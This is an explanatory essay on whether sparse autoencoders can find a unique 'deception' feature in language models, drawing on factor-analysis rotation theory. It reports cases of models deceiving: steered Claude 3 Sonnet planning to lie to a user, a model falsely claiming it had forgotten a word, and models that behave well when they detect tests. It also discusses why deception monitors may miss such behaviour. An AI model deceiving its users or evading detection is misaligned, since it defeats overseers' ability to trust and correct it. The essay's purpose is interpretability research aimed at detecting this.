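# Whether language models have a unique deception feature: rotation, identifiability and sparse dictionaries

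## What would a unique deception feature be?

Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal computations of neural networks to explain their behaviour. One of its main tools for language models is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that breaks a model's internal numbers into thousands or millions of components. People can describe many of these components in a few words. Some respond to text about lying, betrayal or hidden motives, and safety researchers hope to use these to detect when a model is deceiving someone.

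That hope depends on whether a component labelled "deception" is the model's own representation of deception or a by-product of one way of dividing up the numbers, when other ways would have worked as well. Psychologists met this problem about a century ago in factor analysis, a statistical method that explains many test scores by a few hidden abilities. Rotating the hidden factors leaves the fit to the data unchanged, so a good fit doesn't show which factors are real. Researchers can study, both mathematically and experimentally, whether sparse autoencoders avoid this problem and whether a single deception feature exists for them to find.

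### Activation vectors, directions and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. In a transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, every layer adds its results to a running total called the residual stream, so the vector halfway through the model combines what the earlier layers have added.

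A vector of n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space, and a direction is a vector of length one in that space. A vector's projection onto a direction is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and it measures how far the vector extends along that direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the linear representation hypothesis as the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction, the projection roughly measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding or subtracting the direction shifts the model's behaviour accordingly. The survey treats this as an approximation that holds in some settings, since some representations involve nonlinear transformations or several interacting subspaces.

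A feature is a property that the model represents, such as "this text is in French". A trained model doesn't come with a list of its features, so every proposed feature is a hypothesis about the model. We can't assume that each entry of an activation vector corresponds to one feature, because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts and no operation in the residual stream treats its coordinate axes as special.

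According to the superposition hypothesis, neurons respond to several concepts because models represent more features than they have dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular arrows, so any further features must overlap with others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three features share a plane, their arrows 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active with strength t, the projections onto the three arrows are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and setting the negative values to zero recovers all three strengths exactly. If all three are equally active, the arrows cancel, giving the same zero vector as when none is active. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, that is, when only a few are non-zero at once. As Barez and colleagues stress, it remains a hypothesis for large language models;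 neurons can respond to several concepts for other reasons.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If each activation vector is a sum of a few arrows from a large stock, it should be possible to learn the stock from many examples. A sparse autoencoder attempts this with the model

x ≈ Dz

Here x is the activation vector, with n entries. D is the dictionary, a table with n rows and m columns, where each column is one direction and m is usually several times n. The code z is a list of m numbers, nearly all zero, that give the amount of each direction to add. So x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ, where dᵢ is column i of D. Most versions also add a constant offset to this sum. A latent is one unit of the autoencoder, together with its column in D and its entry in z.

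To train one, researchers run the language model over a large body of text and collect its activation vectors. Each vector then goes through these steps:

1. The encoder multiplies x by a learned matrix, adds an offset and sets negative results to zero. The output is a first version of z.
2. A sparsity rule, which differs between designs, keeps most entries of z at or near zero.
3. The decoder multiplies D by z to produce a reconstruction of x.
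4. The training program measures the squared distance between x and its reconstruction, and adjusts the encoder and the dictionary slightly to reduce it.

In the older design the sparsity rule is an L1 penalty, and the program minimises

‖x − Dz‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

where λ sets the price of activity. A penalty on the number of non-zero entries would express the aim more directly, but that number changes only in jumps, and gradient descent needs a slope to follow. The L1 sum supplies one. It also creates a loophole, because the autoencoder could make every entry of z tiny and every column of D long, cutting the penalty without becoming any sparser. Designers close the loophole by fixing the length of the columns or by weighting the penalty by it. A further side effect, called shrinkage, is that the penalty pushes down even those entries that ought to be large.

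Instead of using the penalty, TopK designs keep the k largest entries and set the others to zero. Published values of k are commonly between 32 and 150. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) describes TopK as currently the most popular choice.

Neither objective refers to meaning. Another language model usually writes the labels afterwards, briefly describing what the passages that activate a latent most strongly have in common. The label is thus a summary of text, and a plausible one is weak evidence by itself, because automatic labelling can produce plausible explanations even in random settings, according to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026).

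### Latents, features and probe directions

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that researchers call a "feature": a neuron, a direction, an element of a learned dictionary, and a component of a circuit. The glossary of *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) defines a latent as something the autoencoder has learned, as opposed to a feature of the data. A low reconstruction error does not show that a latent matches a feature of the language model.

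To find a probe direction, researchers label examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, and train a linear classifier to distinguish them using the activation vectors. The classifier's weights form the direction. The researchers name the property in advance and the direction depends on the examples they choose, whereas an autoencoder learns its latents without labels. A successful probe shows that researchers can read the property from the activations, but it does not establish whether the model uses that information.

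A failed linear probe does not show that the property is absent, either. Shi and colleagues describe two independent on-or-off features, with the same probability of being on, that point in opposite directions along a single dimension. The best linear readout explains half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. A readout that treats positive and negative values separately becomes nearly perfect as the features become rare.

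### What counts as deception

Most definitions in the AI literature combine a false belief with a purpose. Peter Park and colleagues define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues give a stricter definition that adds a condition on the deceiver. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adapts this stricter definition to algorithms. In its version, an algorithm deceives if its output intentionally influences the target, the target accepts a false proposition, and the algorithm does not operate as though that proposition were true.

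These conditions exclude simple errors. A model that repeats a common misconception, or invents a citation because it has no better guess, creates a false belief without aiming to. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) uses the term more broadly and counts such hallucinations as "behavioral" deception, which it distinguishes from strategic deception. Strategic deception matters most for the safety argument because ordinary testing can expose errors, while a model that deceives strategically may behave well when it detects a test.

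A program can produce deceptive-looking statements by accident. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a hypothetical program that flips one coin to decide whether to announce insider trading and another to decide whether to say it will admit to the trading. A quarter of its statements describe a cover-up, but the program doesn't select the cover-up for its effect on anyone, so the output alone cannot establish a deceptive mechanism.

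Fiction can be hard to distinguish from deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) examines a test prompt that casts the model as a secret agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all was well and included stage directions about its rigid posture and calm face. The benchmark would mark this answer as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues think it looks more like creative writing, in which the model has no one to deceive. They also set aside conditioned reflexes. For example, a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice may not be trying to make Alice believe anything.

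Secrecy comes closest to deception. A model that declines to reveal a password keeps someone ignorant without telling them anything false. Philosophers disagree about whether deception must aim to create false beliefs or can also consist of preventing true ones (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008). Under the definitions above, withholding information is deception only when it is a means of producing a false belief.

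One latent might respond to stories about liars, another when the model writes a false sentence, and a third when the model tries to mislead its user. These latents would track three different properties, but an automatic labeller could plausibly call each of them "deception".

### The deception-related latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known report of such latents is Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024). The team trained three sparse autoencoders with an L1 penalty on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on any token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

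The latents included ones for treacherous turns, biding one's time while hiding one's strength, and secrecy. An appendix lists ten under "Deception and social manipulation", with descriptions mostly written by Claude. They include latents for people fooling or tricking others, lying about what they have done, and getting close to someone for an ulterior motive. Two of the ten, one for expressions of opinion and one for expressions of empathy, have no obvious link to deceit. The list contains no single latent for deception as such. The top examples for the "treacherous turns" latent came from ordinary prose on topics such as companies that change their terms after a takeover.

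Templeton and colleagues also tested whether the latents affect behaviour. They steered the model by fixing one latent at a chosen value, rebuilding the activation vector from the altered code, adding back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, and letting the model continue. With the secrecy latent at five times its highest observed value, Claude planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user. In another test, they asked the model to forget a word, and it falsely claimed to have done so. Raising a latent for internal conflict, or one for openness and honesty, made it admit that it could not forget the word. These results show that the directions can influence deceptive behaviour. They are weaker evidence about what the model does without steering, because interesting effects typically required values outside the range that the latents reach on ordinary text.

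The team warned against reading much into the findings. They wrote that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different, and that a model trained on many human stories of betrayal would be expected to represent betrayal. They added that the work did not show any of the latents to be useful for safety. The autoencoders had not been trained on conversations in the format that Claude uses with its users. Later tests gave the warning some support. For example, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found in *The Secret Agenda* that latents labelled as deception rarely activated while models lied in a game.

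The claim at issue is that a language model has one feature for deception, that a sparse autoencoder can find it, and that we could detect when the model deceives by monitoring it. This goes further than anything Anthropic asserted. Smith and colleagues call a feature that must activate whenever the model deceives or lies the easiest possible case for a detector based on a model's internals. They do not assume that such a feature exists, and they expect the simpler, reflex-like kinds of deception to have separate mechanisms. Their analogy for a harder case is a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, where moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. Each attack may result from the search for good moves, with no "discovered attack" feature anywhere in the program.

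### Four meanings of "unique"

Calling a deception feature unique can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

A latent is *repeatable* if every training run finds it. Runs start from different random numbers and can end with different dictionaries. Nelson and colleagues call an autoencoder identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data yield nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and sign of the latents. They regard this as a precondition for recovering true concepts, but a repeatable latent may still not match a true concept. Barez and colleagues describe a failure called absorption. For example, a latent for words beginning with S doesn't activate on "short" because a latent for that word has taken over part of its direction. The sparsity rule favors one active latent over two, so every run could make the same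 mistake.

A latent matches a concept *one-to-one* if it is active when the concept is present, inactive otherwise, and no other latent represents that concept. Changing the dictionary size alone can break this match. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary, two related ones in the middle dictionary and eleven in the largest. If every run at the largest size returned the same eleven, the result would be repeatable but still not one-to-one. A "deception" latent could split in the same way into latents for white lies, fraud and bluffing, and a monitor that tracked only one of them would miss the others.

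A latent is *true* if it matches a factor that generated the activations. Suppose that x = D\*z\* plus noise, where the columns of D\* are the model's actual features and z\* holds their strengths. A true latent has the same direction as one column of D\* and is proportional to the corresponding entry of z\*. Researchers can check this in artificial data, where they choose D\*, but in a real language model D\* is unknown and may not exist in this form. A true latent also need not affect the model's behavior. For example, an early layer might write "this statement is false" into the activation vector along a separate direction that no later layer uses. A latent that recovered this direction would be true, but deleting it would not change what the model does.

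Finally, a latent is *used* if the model's behaviour depends on it. The usual test is steering, which several directions can pass. Suppose a later layer uses only the first entry of a two-entry vector. Adding (1, 0), (1, 1) or (1, −1) raises that entry by the same amount, so all three directions pass. Barez and colleagues make a similar point about refusal, the trained habit of declining harmful requests. A single direction can make a model more or less likely to refuse, and the model may still represent refusal in other places and forms.

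## Why do many rotations fit the same data equally well?

Factor analysts work from the correlations between test scores. Suppose a psychologist scores a large group of people on four measures of deceptive behaviour. Two measure concealing (leaving a damaging fact out of a report and hiding a mistake from a supervisor), and two measure fabricating (inventing an alibi and making up a qualification). Suppose also that the two measures in each pair correlate at 0.68, while measures from different pairs correlate at 0.32. The psychologist wants to know whether a single tendency to deceive lies behind all four measures, or whether concealing and fabricating are separate tendencies.

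### The factor model

The model is

x = Λf + ε

Here x is a list of one person's scores on p measures, each standardized to mean 0 and variance 1. The list f holds the person's scores on m factors, where m is smaller than p. Λ is a p-by-m table of loadings, the weights that link each measure to each factor. The remainder ε has one entry per measure, covering measurement error and anything else that affects only that measure.

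Tuazon, Abubo and Olea (2025) list the standard assumptions in *Pairwise Target Rotation for Factor Models*. The factors and remainders all average zero, and the factors are independent of the remainders. The factors each have variance 1. Neither the factors nor the remainders correlate among themselves, so the remainders' covariance matrix, Ψ, has zeros off the diagonal.

These assumptions determine what the correlations between the measures should be. Multiplying x by its own transpose and averaging over people gives

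average of xxᵀ = Λ (average of ffᵀ) Λᵀ + Ψ = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

The terms that mix f with ε average to zero because the two are independent. The average of ffᵀ is the identity matrix I, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because the factors are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The correlation between two measures is therefore the sum, over the factors, of the products of their loadings. Fitting the model means finding Λ and Ψ that bring ΛΛᵀ + Ψ as close as possible to the observed correlations.

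The psychologist might find one factor for concealing and another for fabricating, with loadings of (0.8, 0.2) for both concealing measures and (0.2, 0.8) for both fabricating measures. These loadings imply a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 within each pair and 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 across pairs, exactly matching the observed correlations. The factors explain 0.68 of each measure's variance, so each remainder must have variance 0.32.

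Four measures are too few to determine the variances of the remainders. Anderson and Rubin's classic 1956 guarantee needs at least 2m + 1 measures for m factors, or five for two factors, according to Sturma's *Matching-Criterion for Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis*. To keep the example small, suppose the psychologist already knows these variances. The only remaining freedom is then rotation.

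### Rotating the factors

An orthogonal matrix Q is one for which QQᵀ = I. Multiplying by it rotates a set of points, possibly with a mirror flip, without changing any lengths or angles. Since QQᵀ = I, it can go into the middle of the model for free:

x = Λf + ε = (ΛQ)(Qᵀf) + ε

This is a factor model with loadings ΛQ and factors Qᵀf. The new factors also have variance 1 and do not correlate, because their covariance is QᵀIQ = I. The implied covariance of the measures is

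(ΛQ)(ΛQ)ᵀ + Ψ = ΛQQᵀΛᵀ + Ψ = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

which is what it was before. This holds for every orthogonal Q, so no set of correlations, however precise, can favour one rotation over another. Testing a million more people would reduce the sampling error in the correlations and leave this rotational indeterminacy untouched.

In the deception example, a 45-degree rotation turns the two factors into their sum and difference, each divided by √2. All four measures load (0.8 + 0.2)/√2 ≈ 0.71 on the sum. On the difference, the concealing measures load −0.42 and the fabricating measures +0.42. The sum looks like a general factor for deception, and the difference separates people who mostly fabricate from people who mostly conceal. The implied correlations are 0.50 + 0.18 = 0.68 within pairs and 0.50 − 0.18 = 0.32 across them.

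The two descriptions also make the same predictions for each individual. Someone who scores 1 on concealing and 0 on fabricating has a general deception score of 0.71 and a contrast score of −0.71. For a concealing measure, the original description predicts 0.8, and the rotated description predicts 0.71 × 0.71 + (−0.42) × (−0.71), which is also 0.8.

Each measure can be drawn as an arrow in a plane, with its two loadings as coordinates. The concealing measures share an arrow at 14 degrees to the horizontal axis, and the fabricating measures share one at 76 degrees. The correlations and the variances of the remainders fix the lengths of the arrows and the 62-degree angle between them, but the psychologist chooses the axes and can turn them to any angle. Turning them by 14 degrees, for instance, puts the first axis along the concealing arrow. The concealing measures then load only on the first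 factor, while the fabricating measures load on both, as if fabricating required everything that concealing does and something more. Turning the axes 14 degrees the other way reverses the pattern, as if fabricating were the basic tendency and concealing required something more.

We therefore can't tell from these correlations whether there is a deception factor. A psychologist who reports a general factor and one who reports two separate tendencies have the same evidence, and their models fit it equally well.

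### More factors, and correlated ones

With two factors, a rotation has one free angle. With m factors, Q has m² entries, and requiring QᵀQ = I imposes m(m + 1)/2 independent equations on them, which leaves m(m − 1)/2 free angles. That is 3 angles for three factors, 45 for ten and 4,950 for a hundred.

Even more solutions fit equally well if the factors may correlate, as psychological tendencies often do. Let Φ be the table of correlations between the factors. The covariance of the measures is then ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ. For any invertible matrix R, the loadings ΛR and the factor covariance R⁻¹Φ(Rᵀ)⁻¹ produce the same covariance, as *Pathophysiological Domains Underlying the Metabolic Syndrome*, a 2016 paper on a medical use of factor analysis, explains. Statisticians call this an oblique rotation, although it can change the angles between the axes. With m factors, R has m² free entries. Keeping every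 factor's variance at 1 uses up m of them, so a researcher must impose at least m² − m more restrictions to settle on one solution, as Peeters (2026) notes in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*. With two factors, at least two more restrictions are needed because each axis can turn separately.

In the example, the psychologist can now lay one axis along each arrow. Each measure then loads 0.82 on its own factor and zero on the other, and the factors correlate at 0.47. Measures from different pairs still correlate at 0.82 × 0.47 × 0.82 ≈ 0.32.

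| Description of the factors | Loadings of concealing measures | Loadings of fabricating measures | Correlation between factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealing; fabricating | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0 |
| General deception; contrast | 0.71, −0.42 | 0.71, 0.42 | 0 |
| Concealing; extra for fabricating | 0.82, 0 | 0.39, 0.73 | 0 |
| Correlated concealing and fabricating | 0.82, 0 | 0, 0.82 | 0.47 |

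Researchers can even choose, to some extent, whether the factors correlate. *Rotation to Sparse Loadings using L^p Losses and Related Inference Problems* (2022) describes the usual procedure. Researchers first fit the model with uncorrelated factors, since the loadings can absorb any correlation. They then look for an oblique rotation, which lets the factors correlate, that they can interpret. Psychologists came to prefer simple structure, in which each measure loads on few factors. The last of the table's four rows has the simplest structure.

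A researcher can also remove the freedom to rotate the factors by assuming in advance that certain loadings are zero. If the factors are uncorrelated, a single zero is enough here. Assuming that the concealing measures do not load on the second factor leaves only the solution in the third row of the table, apart from the signs of the factors. Assuming instead that the fabricating measures do not load on it gives the mirror image, which also fits perfectly, so the researcher cannot use the data to choose between the two assumptions.

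### Information beyond the correlations

If the factors and remainders follow normal distributions, as Peeters assumes, the data can't distinguish between the rotations at all. Sums of independent normal variables are normal, so x is normal too, and its averages and covariances determine its whole distribution. Two rotations that imply the same covariances therefore give every possible dataset the same probability. According to *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020), Anderson and Rubin established this in 1956, and textbooks have repeated it ever since.

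Rohe and Zeng argue that the textbook account is incomplete. They rely on James Clerk Maxwell's theorem that normal variables are the only independent variables whose joint distribution stays the same after every rotation. If the real factors are independent and not normal, most rotations will make them dependent, so a statistician can look for the rotation that restores their independence.

Suppose that the concealing and fabricating factors are independent and that each is zero for 90% of people. For the other 10%, each factor is √10 or −√10 with equal probability, so its variance is 1. After the 45-degree rotation, the general factor and the contrast are still uncorrelated, but they are strongly dependent. The contrast is non-zero 97% of the time when the general factor is non-zero, but less than 1% of the time when the general factor is zero.

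The average fourth power distinguishes the original factors from the rotated ones. For a variable with mean 0 and variance 1, this average is called the kurtosis, and it is 3 for a normal variable. It is 10 for each of the original factors and 6.5 for each of the rotated ones. Among all rotations, the total kurtosis is largest for the original axes and those that only swap the factors or flip their signs. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes algorithms that search for hidden directions in this way. The method suits sparse factors well because any variable that is zero more than five-sixths of the time has a kurtosis above 3, as Rohe and Zeng prove.

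The general factor and the contrast are no longer independent, but they still reproduce every person's scores exactly, because x = (ΛQ)(Qᵀf) + ε holds for any distribution of f. A psychologist can therefore use the fourth powers to choose between rotations only with some reason to believe that the factors are independent, which a psychologist who thinks that one tendency encourages the other doesn't have.

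### From factors to dictionaries

The sparse autoencoder's model, x ≈ Dz, has the same form as the factor model, with the dictionary D in place of the loadings and the code z in place of the factor scores. The same trick works on it. For any invertible matrix M with as many rows and columns as there are latents,

Dz = (DM)(M⁻¹z)

so the dictionary DM with the codes M⁻¹z reconstructs every activation vector exactly as well as D with z. If reconstruction were the only aim, the individual columns of D would mean nothing. This is the position of principal component analysis, an older method that finds a few perpendicular directions from which to rebuild the data as accurately as possible. As *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* points out, rotating those directions within the space they span leaves the method's error unchanged.

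A sparse autoencoder is also trained to keep its codes sparse, and most choices of M make them less so. Suppose a dictionary has two perpendicular columns, one for concealing and one for fabricating, and some token activates only concealing, with strength 3. Its code is (3, 0). After a 45-degree rotation, the code is (2.12, −2.12). The sum of absolute values, which an L1 penalty is meant to keep small, rises from 3 to 4.24. An autoencoder that keeps only the largest entry can no longer reconstruct the vector exactly. The usual encoder sets negative results to zero, so it cannot produce the entry −2.12.

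The classical indeterminacy therefore carries over only in part to sparse dictionaries. The factor model's fit depends on Λ only through ΛΛᵀ, which rotations leave unchanged, but a code's sparsity depends on the axes. The matrices M that keep every sparse code equally sparse can only reorder the latents, rescale them or flip their signs. An L1 penalty with columns of fixed length also rules out rescaling. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) explains that all rotations preserve a code's sum of squares, but only those that reorder entries or flip signs preserve the L1 sum for every code.

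Sparsity helps identify directions only to the extent that the data are sparse along them. Suppose that concealing and fabricating are always equally strong when active, and that both are active on a share q of the tokens that activate either. With a separate latent for each, the average L1 penalty per unit of strength is 1 + q. With one latent for deception in general and another for the contrast between the two, it is √2 ≈ 1.41 on every such token. Separate latents therefore have the lower penalty when q is below about 41%, and the general and contrast latents do above that. If two features always occur together, no method that relies on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them without further assumptions, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning.

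Dictionaries also have a freedom that the factor model lacks, because they usually have several times more latents than the activation vector has entries, while a factor analyst uses fewer factors than measures. If the example allows a third column, the dictionary with the lowest loss keeps the concealing and fabricating latents and adds one that points halfway between them, for tokens where both are active. A researcher would probably label the new latent "deception", even if the language model had only the two separate features. Extra columns also let some combinations of columns cancel out, so the same vector can have several codes. Nelson and colleagues show that this problem can persist even when the dictionary is fixed. Because these alternatives don't come from replacing z by M⁻¹z, ruling out rotations does not rule them out. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025)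 notes that recovering a true dictionary requires strong structural assumptions even without noise.

The two methods also differ in what they make sparse. Simple structure means having many zeros in the loadings, so that each test depends on few factors, whereas a sparse autoencoder is trained to have many zeros in the codes, and the columns of D need not be sparse. A psychologist's argument for simple structure therefore doesn't automatically support sparse codes.

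### Rotating the whole activation space

Language models have another rotational freedom that is easy to confuse with this one. An engineer can rotate the entire residual stream and adjust the model's weights to compensate, and the model will still compute the same function. If R is the rotation, each activation vector x becomes Rx, and

Rx ≈ (RD)z

Here R multiplies the dictionary from the left, whereas M multiplied it from the right. All the directions turn together, so the angles between them stay the same, and the code doesn't change either. If a latent for concealing was active on a token before the change, its rotated counterpart is equally active afterwards. A change of coordinates therefore gives no reason to doubt that a deception feature is unique. Factor rotation, by contrast, leaves the activation vectors alone and changes the directions we use to describe them.

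Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tested this freedom in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), using a model with 200 million parameters. Its activation vectors had 1,280 entries each, so a rotation had 818,560 free angles. They applied a random rotation to every matrix that reads from the residual stream and the reverse rotation to every matrix that writes to it. The model's prediction error barely changed, and the change was far smaller than the variation between models trained from different random starting points.

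*ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, explains that the same rotation must apply to the input embeddings, every layer and the output stage. Whether a rotation preserves the model's output also depends on the normalisation step, which rescales the activation vector before each layer uses it. Elhage and colleagues used a version that only divides by the vector's overall size, which a rotation doesn't change. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the entries, which singles out one direction. Engineers can avoid this problem by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring weights, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes.

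Training does not leave the axes entirely arbitrary, even though the architecture permits any choice. Elhage and colleagues found that a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates with unusually large values. The kurtosis across the entries of an activation vector was far above 3, and a random rotation brought it almost exactly to 3. They tentatively attributed this to Adam, a common training algorithm that scales each weight's update separately and so depends on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. The freedom to choose axes matters most when researchers compare models. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports that the coordinates of separately trained small models can differ by what looks like a random rotation.

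## How did psychologists choose a rotation, and did the choice show which factors are real?

In 1904, before anyone had several factors to rotate, the British psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that one general factor, which he called g, explains why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In his model, each score depends on g and on something specific to that test. The correlation between tests i and j is then λᵢλⱼ, the product of their loadings on g. For any four tests, this means that

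r₁₂r₃₄ = r₁₃r₂₄ = r₁₄r₂₃

because each side multiplies the same four loadings. With a single factor there are no axes to turn, so Spearman could check this rule without choosing a rotation.

The four measures of deceptive behaviour fail the check, because the two within-pair correlations multiply to 0.68 × 0.68 ≈ 0.46, while the cross-pair correlations multiply to 0.32 × 0.32 ≈ 0.10. A single tendency to deceive can't produce these correlations. The psychologist needs a second factor, and then has to decide where to put the axes.

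### Simple structure and the return of the general factor

L. L. Thurstone, at the University of Chicago, also thought that one factor was too few. In 1938 he analysed the results of 56 tests taken by 240 volunteers and identified seven "primary abilities": verbal comprehension, word fluency, number, space, memory, perceptual speed and reasoning. He placed the axes by looking for simple structure, which he later spelled out as five conditions on a loading table with m factors:

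1. Every test has at least one zero loading.
2. Every factor has at least m zero loadings.
3. For every pair of factors, several tests load on one and not on the other.
4. If there are four or more factors, many tests load on neither member of any given pair.
5. Few tests load on both members of any given pair.

Thurstone wanted a rotation that identified real abilities as well as making the table easier to read. Most tasks probably don't call on every ability. Comparing two shapes, for example, doesn't require word fluency. If the axes are in the wrong place, most tests will load on most factors. So a position with dozens of near-zero loadings would be a surprising coincidence unless the axes matched something that had helped to produce the scores.

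The conditions also rule out g in advance, because they require every factor to have some zero loadings, and g is supposed to affect every test. In 1939 Hans Eysenck reanalysed Thurstone's data with a method that extracts a general factor first and then narrower ones from what remains. He found a substantial general factor, along with narrower factors that resembled several of Thurstone's abilities. Spearman reworked the same data that year and also found g. Tucker, Koopman and Linn (1969) observe in *Evaluation of Factor Analytic Research Procedures by Means of Simulated Correlation Matrices* that nobody knows the true solution in comparisons of this kind, so researchers have to rely on subjective judgment.

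The two camps later found a model that accommodated both views. In *Factorial Studies of Intelligence*, Thurstone (1941) looked for the primary abilities in eighth-grade children, using new tests written to check his interpretation of word fluency. The abilities were correlated among these children, so he could apply factor analysis to those correlations too. He called the result a second-order factor.

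In the deception example, the oblique solution has a concealing factor and a fabricating factor that correlate at 0.47. Suppose this correlation comes from a general tendency to deceive that affects both factors equally. Each measure then loads 0.57 on the general factor and 0.60 on a narrower factor for its own pair. The implied correlations are the same as before: 0.57² ≈ 0.32 between measures from different pairs and 0.32 + 0.60² = 0.68 between measures in the same pair. One description of the data can therefore include both general deception and separate tendencies to conceal and to fabricate.

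With only two narrower factors, the equal effect is an assumption, because many combinations of unequal effects also give 0.47. We can check whether a single general factor fits when there are four or more. Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift’s Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, reanalysed 24 ability tests that 145 Illinois schoolchildren took in the 1930s. They found verbal, speed, spatial and memory factors, with correlations between 0.25 and 0.43. Applying Spearman's rule to these factors instead of to tests gives three products of 0.11, 0.13 and 0.11, so a single second-order factor fits fairly well. This supports a general factor as a description of how the abilities correlate, but it doesn't show what causes the correlations.

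### Varimax, quartimax and oblique rotation

Thurstone rotated factors by hand, looking at graphs. Henry Kaiser's varimax criterion, published in 1958, gave researchers a formula that a computer could maximise. For p tests it is

V = Σₖ [ (1/p) Σⱼ λⱼₖ⁴ − ((1/p) Σⱼ λⱼₖ²)² ]

where λⱼₖ is the loading of test j on factor k. The expression in square brackets is the variance of the squared loadings in one column of the table. It is large when a factor has some strong loadings and some weak ones, and zero when all its loadings are equally strong. Squaring makes a loading of −0.8 count the same as one of 0.8.

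For the deception measures, the solution with loadings of 0.8 and 0.2 has a varimax score of V = 0.18, the highest that any rotation with uncorrelated factors can reach. The solution with a general deception factor and a contrast has V = 0, the lowest possible score, because all four measures load equally strongly on each of its factors.

Quartimax, a slightly older criterion, maximises the sum of all the fourth powers:

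Q = Σⱼ Σₖ λⱼₖ⁴

An orthogonal rotation leaves each test's sum of squared loadings unchanged, so Q is large when most of that sum comes from one factor for each test. That factor can be the same for every test, so quartimax can favour a general factor.

On the original correlations, quartimax and varimax choose the same axes, but they choose different ones if concealing and fabricating are more closely related. If the cross-pair correlations are 0.50 instead of 0.32, and the within-pair correlations are still 0.68, the two arrows are 43 degrees apart. Quartimax switches to the general factor when the angle is below 45 degrees. The table compares both criteria with direct quartimin, an oblique method that minimises the products of each test's squared loadings on different factors.

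| Criterion | Loadings of concealing measures | Loadings of fabricating measures | Correlation between factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varimax | 0.76, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.76 | 0 |
| Quartimax | 0.77, −0.30 | 0.77, 0.30 | 0 |
| Direct quartimin | 0.82, 0 | 0, 0.82 | 0.74 |

A psychologist would report two separate tendencies using varimax, general deception using quartimax, or two closely related tendencies using direct quartimin, and these reports would differ only because of the criterion.

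Preacher and MacCallum recommend oblique rotation because psychological factors are usually correlated, and an oblique method will still give nearly perpendicular axes if they are not. This is good advice because it avoids an unnecessary assumption, but it doesn't show whether the axes with the most zero loadings are the causes.

### Tests with known answers

Researchers have tested whether rotation recovers causes by applying it to objects whose properties they already knew. Thurstone began with boxes. He computed 20 quantities from each box's length, width and height, and tried to recover the three dimensions from the correlations. Nine quantities depended on a single dimension, through its square, logarithm or exponential. Another nine depended on two dimensions, such as the area of a face, and the last two depended on all three. Thurstone let the factors correlate because, as Preacher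 and MacCallum explain, a tall box is more likely than a short one to be thick and wide too. His three factors matched length, width and height.

The choice of quantities helps to explain this success. For each dimension, nine of the 20 quantities don't depend on it, which supplies the zeros that simple structure needs, and three depend on it alone. The factor model assumes that measures are weighted sums of the factors. Many of Thurstone's quantities aren't, but the pattern was clear enough for the method to work anyway.

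Raymond Cattell and Kern Dickman tested rotation on physical objects in 1962. They measured the behavior of balls that differed in known properties, such as size, weight and elasticity, and recovered the physical influences by oblique rotation. Cattell and Gorsuch (1963), in *The Uniqueness and Significance of Simple Structure*, then compared the ball data with two sets of relatively random data. They searched each set from different starting positions for the oblique axes that gave the most near-zero loadings. In the ball data, the searches ended at more similar axes, and the best position had more near-zero loadings than in the random data.

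Real structure can therefore make a solution more repeatable, which helps researchers tell a meaningful pattern from an accident of the search. But a repeatable solution needn't consist of the basic causes. For example, if three measures of a set of rectangles depend only on length plus width, and three others only on length minus width, rotating to simple structure will reliably produce one factor for size and another for elongation. If each measure instead depended on length alone or width alone, the same rectangles would yield factors for length and width. John Overall made a related objection in 1964, arguing that factors from measurements of physical objects need not be the dimensions we would normally use to describe those objects.

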